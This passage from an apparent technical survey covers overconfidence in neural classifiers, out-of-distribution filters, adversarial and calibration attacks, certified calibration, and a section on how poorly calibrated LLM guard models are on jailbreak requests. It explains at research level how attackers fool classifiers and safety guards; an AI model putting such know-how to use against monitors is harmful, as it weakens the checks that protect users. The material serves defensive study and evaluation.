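The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slopes in every direction within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The theorem covers "almost any" input, excluding only inputs in directions where two classes tie for the largest slope.

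Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by T only divides the slopes by T. The 28-kilogram dog is 20 kilograms past the point where the classifier is undecided. A temperature of 2 halves its logit gap from 10 to 5, and its confidence is still 0.993. In general, the network reaches each level of confidence T times as far from the undecided point. A temperature of 100 would lower the confidence for the horse to 0.88, but it would also lower the confidence for the dog to 0.52. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can solve the problem.

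Temperature scaling also does little to help networks distinguish unseen classes from familiar ones in ordinary photographs. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes and tested them on 266 others. Scaling had at best a mild effect on how well the networks' uncertainty separated the two groups.

### Radial basis function networks

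Not every classifier extrapolates in straight lines. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

logit of k at x = Σ w(k, i) × e^(−γ × (distance from x to example i)²).

Each bump has height 1 at its own training example and falls towards zero with distance, faster for larger γ. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K. An RBF network trained on the weights of cats and dogs would give the horse a confidence of about 0.5.

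Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.64. Beyond it, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11.

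RBF networks are difficult to train, so Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tested a compromise, a deep image network that replaces each logit z with e^(−z²) before the softmax, so that very large logits give every class nearly the same probability. The network did not consistently beat ordinary ones at separating known from unseen ImageNet classes. Both sets of classes come from the same photograph collection, so images of an unseen class need not produce unusually large logits.

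### Noise, house numbers and other photographs

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, usually scaled to 1, so it does not prove that a network will be confident about any actual image. Hein and colleagues tested whether networks behave similarly when pixels stay within their range. They multiplied random-noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1, and 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 0.95.

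They also measured average confidence on several kinds of valid image. To make noise, they shuffled the pixels of training photographs or chose pixel values at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. To make "optimised noise", they searched for the changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that most raised the network's confidence.

The same noise served for a new training method. Half of each training batch consisted of photographs and half of noise, and the network minimised

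average loss on photographs + λ × average log confidence on noise.

The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first optimises each noise image to raise the network's confidence, then penalises the confidence on the resulting worst-case image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

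| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET almost eliminated confidence on optimised noise without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show different classes. Noise looks so unlike a photograph that a network can learn to give it low confidence without changing its response to photographs. The penalty doesn't teach the network which photographs should get low confidence. Similarly, in networks trained on handwritten digits, ACET lowered average confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752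 on handwritten letters.

The improvement on house numbers is less certain. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with another network in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. ACET again lowered confidence on optimised noise to the minimum, from 0.989 to 0.100, and again left it high on CIFAR-100, at 0.824 compared with 0.860 for ordinary training. On house numbers, it lowered confidence only from 0.842 to 0.822. The benefit for real images apparently depends on details of the training.

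Training images closer to the data might teach the network more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained a small network to give uniform answers on 100 points outside the clusters. The network stayed overconfident in areas near the clusters when these points were scattered over a wide square. When they came from a smaller square around the clusters, its confidence was low everywhere except at the clusters.

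Tang and colleagues applied a similar idea to images. Their method encodes each training image as a short list of numbers, blends the lists of neighbouring but dissimilar images, and decodes the blends into pictures with features of several classes. It then trains the network to assign every class the same probability on these pictures. Average confidence fell to 0.132 on house numbers, but only to 0.648 on CIFAR-100, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.8% to 7.5%.

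With more classes, confidence on outside images is lower but still far above the minimum. Tang and colleagues measured an ordinary ImageNet network's average confidence at 0.797 on its own test images and between 0.36 and 0.48 on five outside collections. The minimum, with confidence spread evenly over 1,000 classes, is 0.001.

### Why confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images

In these CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, ordinary networks were less confident on every real out-of-distribution dataset than on their own test images, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in eight datasets of images and text. They trained a simple model to tell test data from training data. The better it did, the closer the original classifier's predictions came to a constant prediction equal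 to the class frequencies in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. A trained network's weights respond most strongly to directions that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image aligns less with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. In the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone produced probabilities close to the class frequencies in the training data.

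Both results can be true because they describe different changes. Multiplying an image by ten enlarges the signal, while replacing it with an unfamiliar image of normal brightness often reduces the signal. The reduction can be small, as the average confidence of 0.800 on house numbers shows, and Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. The constant answer is not always cautious, either. If 95% of a hospital's training scans are healthy, a classifier that falls back on class frequencies will call an unfamiliar scan healthy with a confidence of 0.95.

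### Networks designed to be uncertain far from the data

Some changes to the architecture limit confidence far from the data without making it uniform. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and averages the predictions. For two classes, the confidence far from the data then approaches a limit below 1, because uncertainty about the logit gap grows with the gap. If the average gap and its standard deviation both grow by 0.5 per unit of distance, then far from the data about 84% of the networks drawn from the distribution give one class a confidence near 1 and 16% give the other class a confidence near 1, so the averaged confidence is about 0.84. A later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), points out that this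 limit need not be uniform and proposes an extension to correct it.

Layer normalisation, which Vision Transformers use, rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. A network that contains it is no longer linear in each region, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover it. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network trained to predict numbers bounded for every input. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. Bounded outputs still allow high confidence, since a gap of 5 between the logits of a two-class classifier gives a confidence of 0.993.

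Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, presented the first modified ReLU network with a proof that its answers become uniform far from the data. It combines the softmax with estimates of how common an input is inside and outside the training distribution:

P(class k) = (p_in × softmax probability of k + p_out / K) / (p_in + p_out).

Here p_in and p_out are probability densities, each modelled as a sum of Gaussian bumps. The method keeps the bumps in p_out wider than those in p_in, so far from the data the density ratio p_out / p_in grows without limit and the probability of each class approaches 1/K. With ten classes and a density ratio of 100, no class can have a probability above about 0.109, whatever the softmax output.

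Meinke and Hein tested their method on 200 noise images, optimising each one within a region where the method guarantees a confidence of at most 0.11. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more confident about all of these images than about the median CIFAR-10 photograph, while the modified network was less confident about all of them.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replaced the densities with a small second network that estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution:

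P(class k) = q × softmax probability of k + (1 − q) / K.

If the softmax gives a class 0.99 but q is 0.02, a ten-class system reports about 0.12. The weights in the second network's last layer are all constrained to be negative so that q approaches zero far from the data. The ReLU units feeding this layer never output negative values, and along almost any ray some of their outputs grow without limit, so the negative weights push the score ever lower. In an ordinary network, the same linear growth causes overconfidence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

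Neither design solves the problem of unfamiliar classes whose photographs resemble the training data. When Meinke and colleagues trained their system on CIFAR-100 and used its confidence to detect CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.766, slightly below the 0.777 of an ordinary network. They note that the earlier density method gives no benefit over training on outside images, except for inputs very far from the training data. A photograph of a fox in a garden is not far from photographs of dogs in gardens by any measure these guarantees use.

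Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained guaranteed limits on confidence for some nearby images by training on a large collection of outside photographs. For a given image, their method calculates the highest confidence that small pixel changes could produce. For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, it guarantees that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence stays below 0.227 if no pixel changes by more than 0.01. The guarantee covers that photograph and its slight variations, not chimpanzees in general. When Meinke and colleagues retrained such a network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87%.

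## Why calibration says nothing about inputs chosen by an adversary

Calibration describes how often a classifier is wrong on average. An adversary looks for the particular inputs on which it is wrong.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.99. About 100 of them are wrong. If an attacker submits only those inputs, the classifier's accuracy is 0% at 99% confidence, even though the classifier itself has not changed. An attacker who can check the answers needs about 100 tries on average to find the first error, and can then submit that input repeatedly.

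In importance-weighting terms, the attacker gives each wrong answer a weight of 100 and each right answer a weight of zero. To cover this attack, multicalibration would have to include this weighting in its collection H and require the weighted average of correctness minus confidence to be close to zero. At confidence 0.99, that average is 0.01 × 100 × (0 − 0.99) = −0.99. No recalibration can bring it to zero while the classifier still makes errors at a confidence well above zero.

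Under covariate shift, a classifier stays calibrated if its confidence equals the chance of a correct answer on every input. An attacker who knows the correct labels can still break that calibration. If a classifier reads 100 ambiguous scans at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, the attacker can submit only the 40 it got wrong. This is not a covariate shift, because the attacker selects scans by their labels.

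### Small changes, knowledge and budget

Attackers can also create errors. In the most studied kind of attack, they add a barely noticeable change δ to an input x so that the classifier misclassifies x + δ. The attacker's budget is the largest size of δ that a study allows.

Researchers measure that size in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing each by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. In text, attackers replace words or characters, and researchers limit how much the new text may differ from the original.

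Researchers also state what the attacker knows. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes white-box attacks, which use the network's architecture, weights and gradients, from black-box attacks, which only query its outputs. Black-box attackers often develop the attack on a substitute network first.

A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the confidence in a wrong class, adjust the pixels accordingly, and repeat within the budget. If y is the correct class, the aim is to find

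the largest confidence in any class k ≠ y at x + δ, with the size of δ at most ε.

Hein and colleagues measured the effect on the same networks whose confidence they had tested on noise and unfamiliar photographs. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, or 0.3 for handwritten digits. The table shows average confidence and the AUROC of a filter that treats low confidence as suspicious. The last two columns are for networks trained with ACET, which penalises confidence on optimised noise.

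| Training data | Confidence, ordinary images | Confidence, adversarial images | AUROC | Adversarial confidence with ACET | AUROC with ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 | 0.854 | 0.692 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.369 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.633 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.863 | 0.267 |

On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image had lower confidence than an ordinary one in only 3.4% of random pairs. A confidence threshold would therefore keep the adversarial images and reject ordinary ones. A filter that instead rejected images with very high confidence would catch these attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could stop the search at an ordinary level of confidence.

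ACET lowered the confidence on adversarial images even though it trains only on noise. With ACET, the filter's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.512, about as good as guessing.

Attacks that aim only to change the label can leave the model less confident than it is on ordinary inputs. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model that classified film reviews had an average confidence of 97% on the original reviews and 86% on adversarial versions. That drop helps a filter somewhat, but a user who reads 86% as the probability that the label is correct is still badly misled.

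### Why recalibration does not help

Temperature scaling only divides the gaps between logits by a constant, T. An attack that widens the gap between the wrong class's logit and every other logit therefore raises the model's confidence in the wrong class at every temperature.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for bird, and an attack changes them to 2, 12 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the attack changes the prediction from "dog" with confidence 0.94 to "cat" with confidence above 0.999. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the confidence in "dog" to 0.74, but the confidence in "cat" only to 0.99. More flexible recalibration methods that use only the confidence have the same problem. If such a method always gives a higher output for a higher confidence, it keeps all inputs in the same order, so the AUROC of a confidence filter does not change.

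The attacker also has the advantage of acting after calibration. An engineer fits the temperature to past inputs, and the attacker then searches for errors in the calibrated system. If the engineer labels the attacks and recalibrates, the attacker can search again. Successful attacks lower accuracy at a given confidence, just as inputs from unseen classes do, but the attacker can change the share of attacks in the traffic from one day to the next, so no fixed correction fits for long.

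Extreme temperatures can make a classifier look harder to attack. The film-review model of Raina and colleagues was 89% accurate on the original texts, and four standard attacks reduced this to between 18% and 31%. A very low temperature raised the model's average confidence to 99.98% and its accuracy under the same attacks to between 38% and 66%. But temperature never changes the predicted class, so every text that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacks failed more often because they search by measuring how trial changes to the text affect the confidence, which hardly moves when it is near 100%.

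An attacker can undo this by applying a different temperature during the search, and doing so removed most of the apparent gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues found the same illusory gain in a training method that was meant to improve robustness but also made the model overconfident. They recommend testing robustness at several temperatures.

### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also damage calibration without causing any new errors. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes altering images to change a network's confidence while keeping its predicted label the same. The most harmful version lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.

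The largest possible damage follows from the definition of ECE. Let A be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of classes. At worst, every right answer has the minimum confidence of 1/K, and every wrong answer has a confidence of 1. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 1 − 1/K for the first group and 1 for the second, so

ECE = A(1 − 1/K) + (1 − A) = 1 − A/K.

The maximum expected calibration error (ECE) for a network with 100 classes and an accuracy of 0.881 is 0.991. The black-box attack raised the ECE of such a network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, from 0.052 to 0.606, using an average of 73 queries per image. It didn't reach the maximum because it had a limited number of search steps.

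When a network is usually right, an attack can worsen its calibration more by lowering its confidence than by raising it. An attack that only lowered confidence raised the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.540, while one that only raised confidence brought it to 0.124, close to the network's error rate. Raising the confidence of an underconfident Vision Transformer improved its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043.

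Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's ECE to 0.034 on ordinary images, but the attack then raised it to 0.643. The best defence for this network was compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed to counter such attacks. It moves low confidences into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is seldom truly unsure. With this defence, the ECE after the attack was 0.218, still about four times the network's original ECE. The method may also raise a confidence that was rightly low, which removes a correct warning.

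Averaging the outputs of two different networks, a Vision Transformer and a ResNet, gave partial protection. When the attack lowered confidence and targeted only the Vision Transformer, the ECE of the averaged outputs rose from 0.028 to 0.091 in the black-box version and to 0.048 in the white-box version.

A hospital that checks only accuracy would not notice an attack that changes a model's confidence but not its readings. Lower confidence on correct readings would send those scans to doctors, and higher confidence on incorrect ones would let them through. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that uses confidence to set the price of credit. Distorted confidence could lead the lender to underestimate the risk of default or to charge uncompetitive rates. If the lender monitors calibration,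 an attacker might force it to withdraw the system.

Very small changes to an input can make a network's confidence much less accurate. Emde and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which raised a network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its predicted labels.

### Guard classifiers for language models

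Guard models are text classifiers that check users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses. In ordinary use, they face deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a chatbot produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Each guard is itself a language model, and they calculated its confidence from the logits of its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

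Even on the general benchmarks, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. Most of the guards examined closely gave more than half of their answers with over 90% confidence. On jailbreak requests, the guard WildGuard had the highest F1 score, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the guard flags.

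Overconfidence alone cannot explain that ECE. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the answers are wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. If the F1 score and the ECE describe the same answers, most of the ECE must come from correct answers given with low confidence. In that case, lowering the guard's confidence would not be the remedy.

The guards were generally better calibrated on responses to jailbreaks than on the jailbreak requests. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because attacks change the wording of requests more than the wording of responses. Calibration still depended on which chatbot had written the response, with WildGuard's ECE ranging from 9.2% for one chatbot to 37.3% for another.

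They tried three kinds of recalibration on the general benchmarks:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on one small dataset and applied to all, reduced WildGuard's average ECE on requests only from 14.4% to 14.0%. It helped more on responses, where the ECE of an early guard called Llama-Guard fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but it worsened the best-calibrated guard there, from 11.4% to 14.5%.
- Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides the guard's probabilities by those it gives to an empty message. It improved average calibration on requests for every guard except WildGuard, whose ECE rose to 24.1%.
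- Batch calibration estimates the guard's bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs. It made average calibration on requests worse for all six guards tested on them.

Contextual calibration shifts WildGuard's predictions sharply toward "harmful" because WildGuard gives an empty message a 99.5% probability of being safe. The method divides the probability of "safe" by 0.995 and the probability of "harmful" by 0.005, then rescales the two so they sum to one. A request with a 90% probability of being safe ends up at about 4%. This lowered the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a dataset of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a dataset from OpenAI.

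Some of the guards' probabilities depend on things that should not matter. Llama-Guard gave a message consisting only of the word "unsafe" an 18.2% probability of being safe, compared with 75.5% for an empty message. Liu and colleagues paired harmful and harmless requests with empty responses, which contain nothing harmful. Three versions of Llama-Guard gave these responses an average probability of being safe of between 16% and 29% when the request was harmful, and about 63% when it was harmless.

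### Training on attacks

The most established defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained image networks with conventionally trained networks of the same designs. The conventional networks were highly confident even in their mistakes, and under a white-box attack they were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident on both ordinary and attacked images.

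Lower overconfidence does not guarantee better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues measured overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong answers, which also falls if a network becomes less confident about everything. They found that adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated on ordinary images. In experiments by Emde and colleagues, adversarial training raised the ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 3.1% to 20.7%, but it also made calibration harder to manipulate. On ImageNet, the strongest attack within 2 brightness levels raised the ECE of an adversarially trained network from 9.0% to 13.5%, while the ECE of a network without such training rose to 47.2%.

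The protection is also weaker against attacks unlike those used in training. Grabinski and colleagues found that, under an unfamiliar black-box attack, confidence predicted errors about as poorly in adversarially trained networks as in conventional ones.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, attribute this to what the networks learn. Standard adversarial training demands high confidence in the correct class for every change within the budget, and nothing tells the network how to behave beyond it. Their method instead teaches the network to become unsure as the change grows. For a change δ and budget ε, the target probabilities are

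λ × (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) × 1/K,

with λ = (1 − size of δ / ε)^10, falling to zero at the edge of the budget. With ten classes, a change of one tenth of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35 and a target of about 0.41 for the correct class. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, so all classes have a target close to 0.1. The system then rejects inputs with low confidence.

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of the unaltered images that the network classified correctly. They then tested the method with many attacks, including some designed to maximise confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives the share of errors among accepted inputs for standard adversarial training and for the confidence-calibrated version. Both networks were trained only on the attack in the first row.

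| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated | House numbers, standard | House numbers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per pixel (L∞) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| Up to 0.06 per pixel (L∞) | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2 norm up to 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| L0 norm up to 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

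The new method did much better against several kinds of attack it had not trained on, and its error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for the other method. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse against the attack used in training, and both methods failed when the attack budget was doubled. Against the L2 attack, it helped most on house numbers, but even there 29% of the accepted answers were wrong, so the model's confidence in them was no longer a usable probability.

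These error rates are also only lower bounds, because a better attack might find more errors. On house numbers, the strongest single attack within the training budget produced 23.6% errors, and combining all the attacks raised the figure to 39.1%.

### Certified calibration

A certificate is a proof that covers every change to an input within a budget, so it removes the need to search for attacks. Emde and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's answers. For each input, it gives a radius, measured in the L2 norm, within which the predicted class cannot change, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence within that radius.

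These limits are enough to calculate the worst possible Brier score. Since the attacker cannot change any label, the worst case is the lowest confidence for right answers and the highest for wrong ones:

worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for right answers and u² for wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives three right answers with a confidence of 0.9, which an attacker could lower to 0.7, and one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6, which an attacker could raise to 0.8. The Brier score is about 0.10 without an attack and at most 0.23 with one.

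The ECE is harder to bound because a change in confidence can also move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the combination of confidences and bins that gives the highest ECE. If the solver misses the true maximum, its answer is too low, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the approximate bound on the ECE was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05, 27.8% at 0.2, 49.3% at 0.5 and 56.4% at 1.0. Spread evenly over an image, a change with an L2 norm of 0.05 shifts each pixel value by less than a quarter of one brightness level, and a change with a norm of 1.0 shifts each by between four and five levels. Further training on attacks against calibration lowered the bound at a radius of 1.0 to 47.1%. On ImageNet, the same kind of training lowered the bound by only one or two percentage points.

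The bound covers only predictions whose label is certified at the chosen radius. At a radius of 1.0, the CIFAR-10 networks had certified correct labels for only 35% to 38% of the test images. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who make changes larger than the radius or pick unaltered images that the network gets wrong. For a certified wrong answer at 0.99 confidence, the certificate guarantees that small changes leave the answer wrong and limits how much they can move the confidence.

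## Filters that read the trained classifier

Recalibration does not help with unseen classes or attacks, so engineers try to filter out such inputs. The simplest filters compute a score from numbers the trained classifier already produces, without a second network or examples of unwanted inputs.

A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, such as the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, and its last layer turns those features into logits. A filter can use the features, the logits or both. Engineers can set the filter's threshold using only ordinary inputs.

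### Scores from the logits

The standard baseline is the classifier's confidence, which this literature calls the maximum softmax probability:

score(x) = largest softmax probability at x.

ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modifies the input and the temperature before computing the confidence:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log confidence at x),

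score(x) = largest softmax probability at x′ with all logits divided by T.

The first step moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. The method relies on confidence rising more for ordinary images than for out-of-distribution ones.

The temperature in ODIN is often very high, such as 1,000. At such temperatures the confidence is approximately

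(1/K) × (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T),

so the filter ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average. This can change their order. The logits (4, 3, −10) and (4, 2.3, 2.3) both give a confidence of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, but they give 0.46 and 0.37 at a temperature of 10.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, at a temperature of 1, as

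E(x) = −log Σ e^(logit of class k),

and reject inputs with high energy. The logits (10, 4, 3) and (5, −1, −2) both give a confidence of 0.997, because the second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each logit. Their energies are about −10 and −5. The two scores are related by

log confidence = E(x) + largest logit,

so the confidence loses the difference in energy when the largest logit cancels it. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave one of its own test photographs a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

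Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ordinary inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the training loss does not require low energy, since adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. So trained networks only tend to give ordinary inputs low energy, perhaps because, as Kang and colleagues found, unfamiliar images often produce a weaker signal inside the network.

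The tendency reverses when the signal grows. In the earlier example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs by weight, suppose the logit for "cat" is always 0. A 28-kilogram dog then has an energy of about −10 and a 408-kilogram horse has an energy of −200, so an energy filter would rate the horse as more ordinary than the dog.

On six outside image collections, the energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate from 51% to 33% but raised its average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On images of house numbers, the miss rate fell from 48% to 36% even though the AUROC also fell slightly, which means that energy separated these images better near the chosen threshold but not overall.

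### Distances between features

Other filters measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average features μ(k) of each class k and a covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary around those averages:

distance(x) = smallest value over k of (f(x) − μ(k))ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(k)),

where f(x) is the list of features. Multiplying by the inverse of C makes a departure count for more in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. Suppose there are two independent features, with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An input 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

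The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single average over all classes. This discounts features that are unusual for every class and so are little help in judging whether an input fits one of them. Some recent versions also scale each list of features to length 1 before measuring distances.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It scales the features to length 1 and takes

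distance(x) = distance from x to its m-th nearest training example,

with m chosen in advance. The system must store the features of many training examples and search through them for every input.

How well these filters work also depends on which layer they read. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studied networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. Mahalanobis distances separated unknown objects from known ones best when computed from the last layer before those that serve only the known classes, and separation worsened quickly in later layers. One network labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but the giraffe's features were farther from the known classes than those of nearly all the reference objects.

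### Combining features and logits

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, adds an imaginary class for unfamiliar inputs. It first finds the directions in which the features of training examples vary most. The part of an input's features that lies outside those directions is its residual, r(x). ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, which puts it on the scale of the ordinary logits, and treats the result as one more logit:

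suspicion(x) = e^(α × length of r(x)) / (e^(α × length of r(x)) + Σ e^(logit of class k)).

The sum in the denominator is e^(−E(x)), so ViM ranks inputs by (α × length of r(x)) + E(x). An input with an energy of −10 and a virtual logit of 4 gets a suspicion of about 0.002, while one with an energy of −5 and a virtual logit of 7 gets 0.88.

Two other methods change the features before computing a logit score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

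### How the scores rank

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules, including a ban on tuning with the test images. It divided outside images into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near images were photographs of other objects, and the far images included digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, it divided the images by how hard they were for existing filters, which itself creates part of the gap between near and far. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

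| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
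| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No score is best in every test. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near images, the nearest-neighbour score is the best for CIFAR-10 but among the worst for ImageNet. Newer methods improve most on far images. On near images for ImageNet, the best score in the table beats plain confidence by only 0.022. Temperature scaling improves the confidence filter slightly, by 0.001 to 0.023.

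Filter rankings can also change from one network to another. ASH was designed for convolutional networks such as ResNet. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on Swin-T, a small vision transformer, ASH's average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.454, worse than guessing, compared with 0.825 for confidence. An engineer who picks a filter from a published ranking therefore needs to test it on the network it will protect.

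These tests count only unseen classes as unwanted. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes counted as ordinary. On near images for ImageNet, the AUROC of most filters fell by more than 0.1, and confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The filters often rejected these pictures of known classes. Some of those rejections would be useful, because the classifier was right on only 54% of the enlarged ordinary set, but others would discard correct answers.

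### A harder test from inside ImageNet

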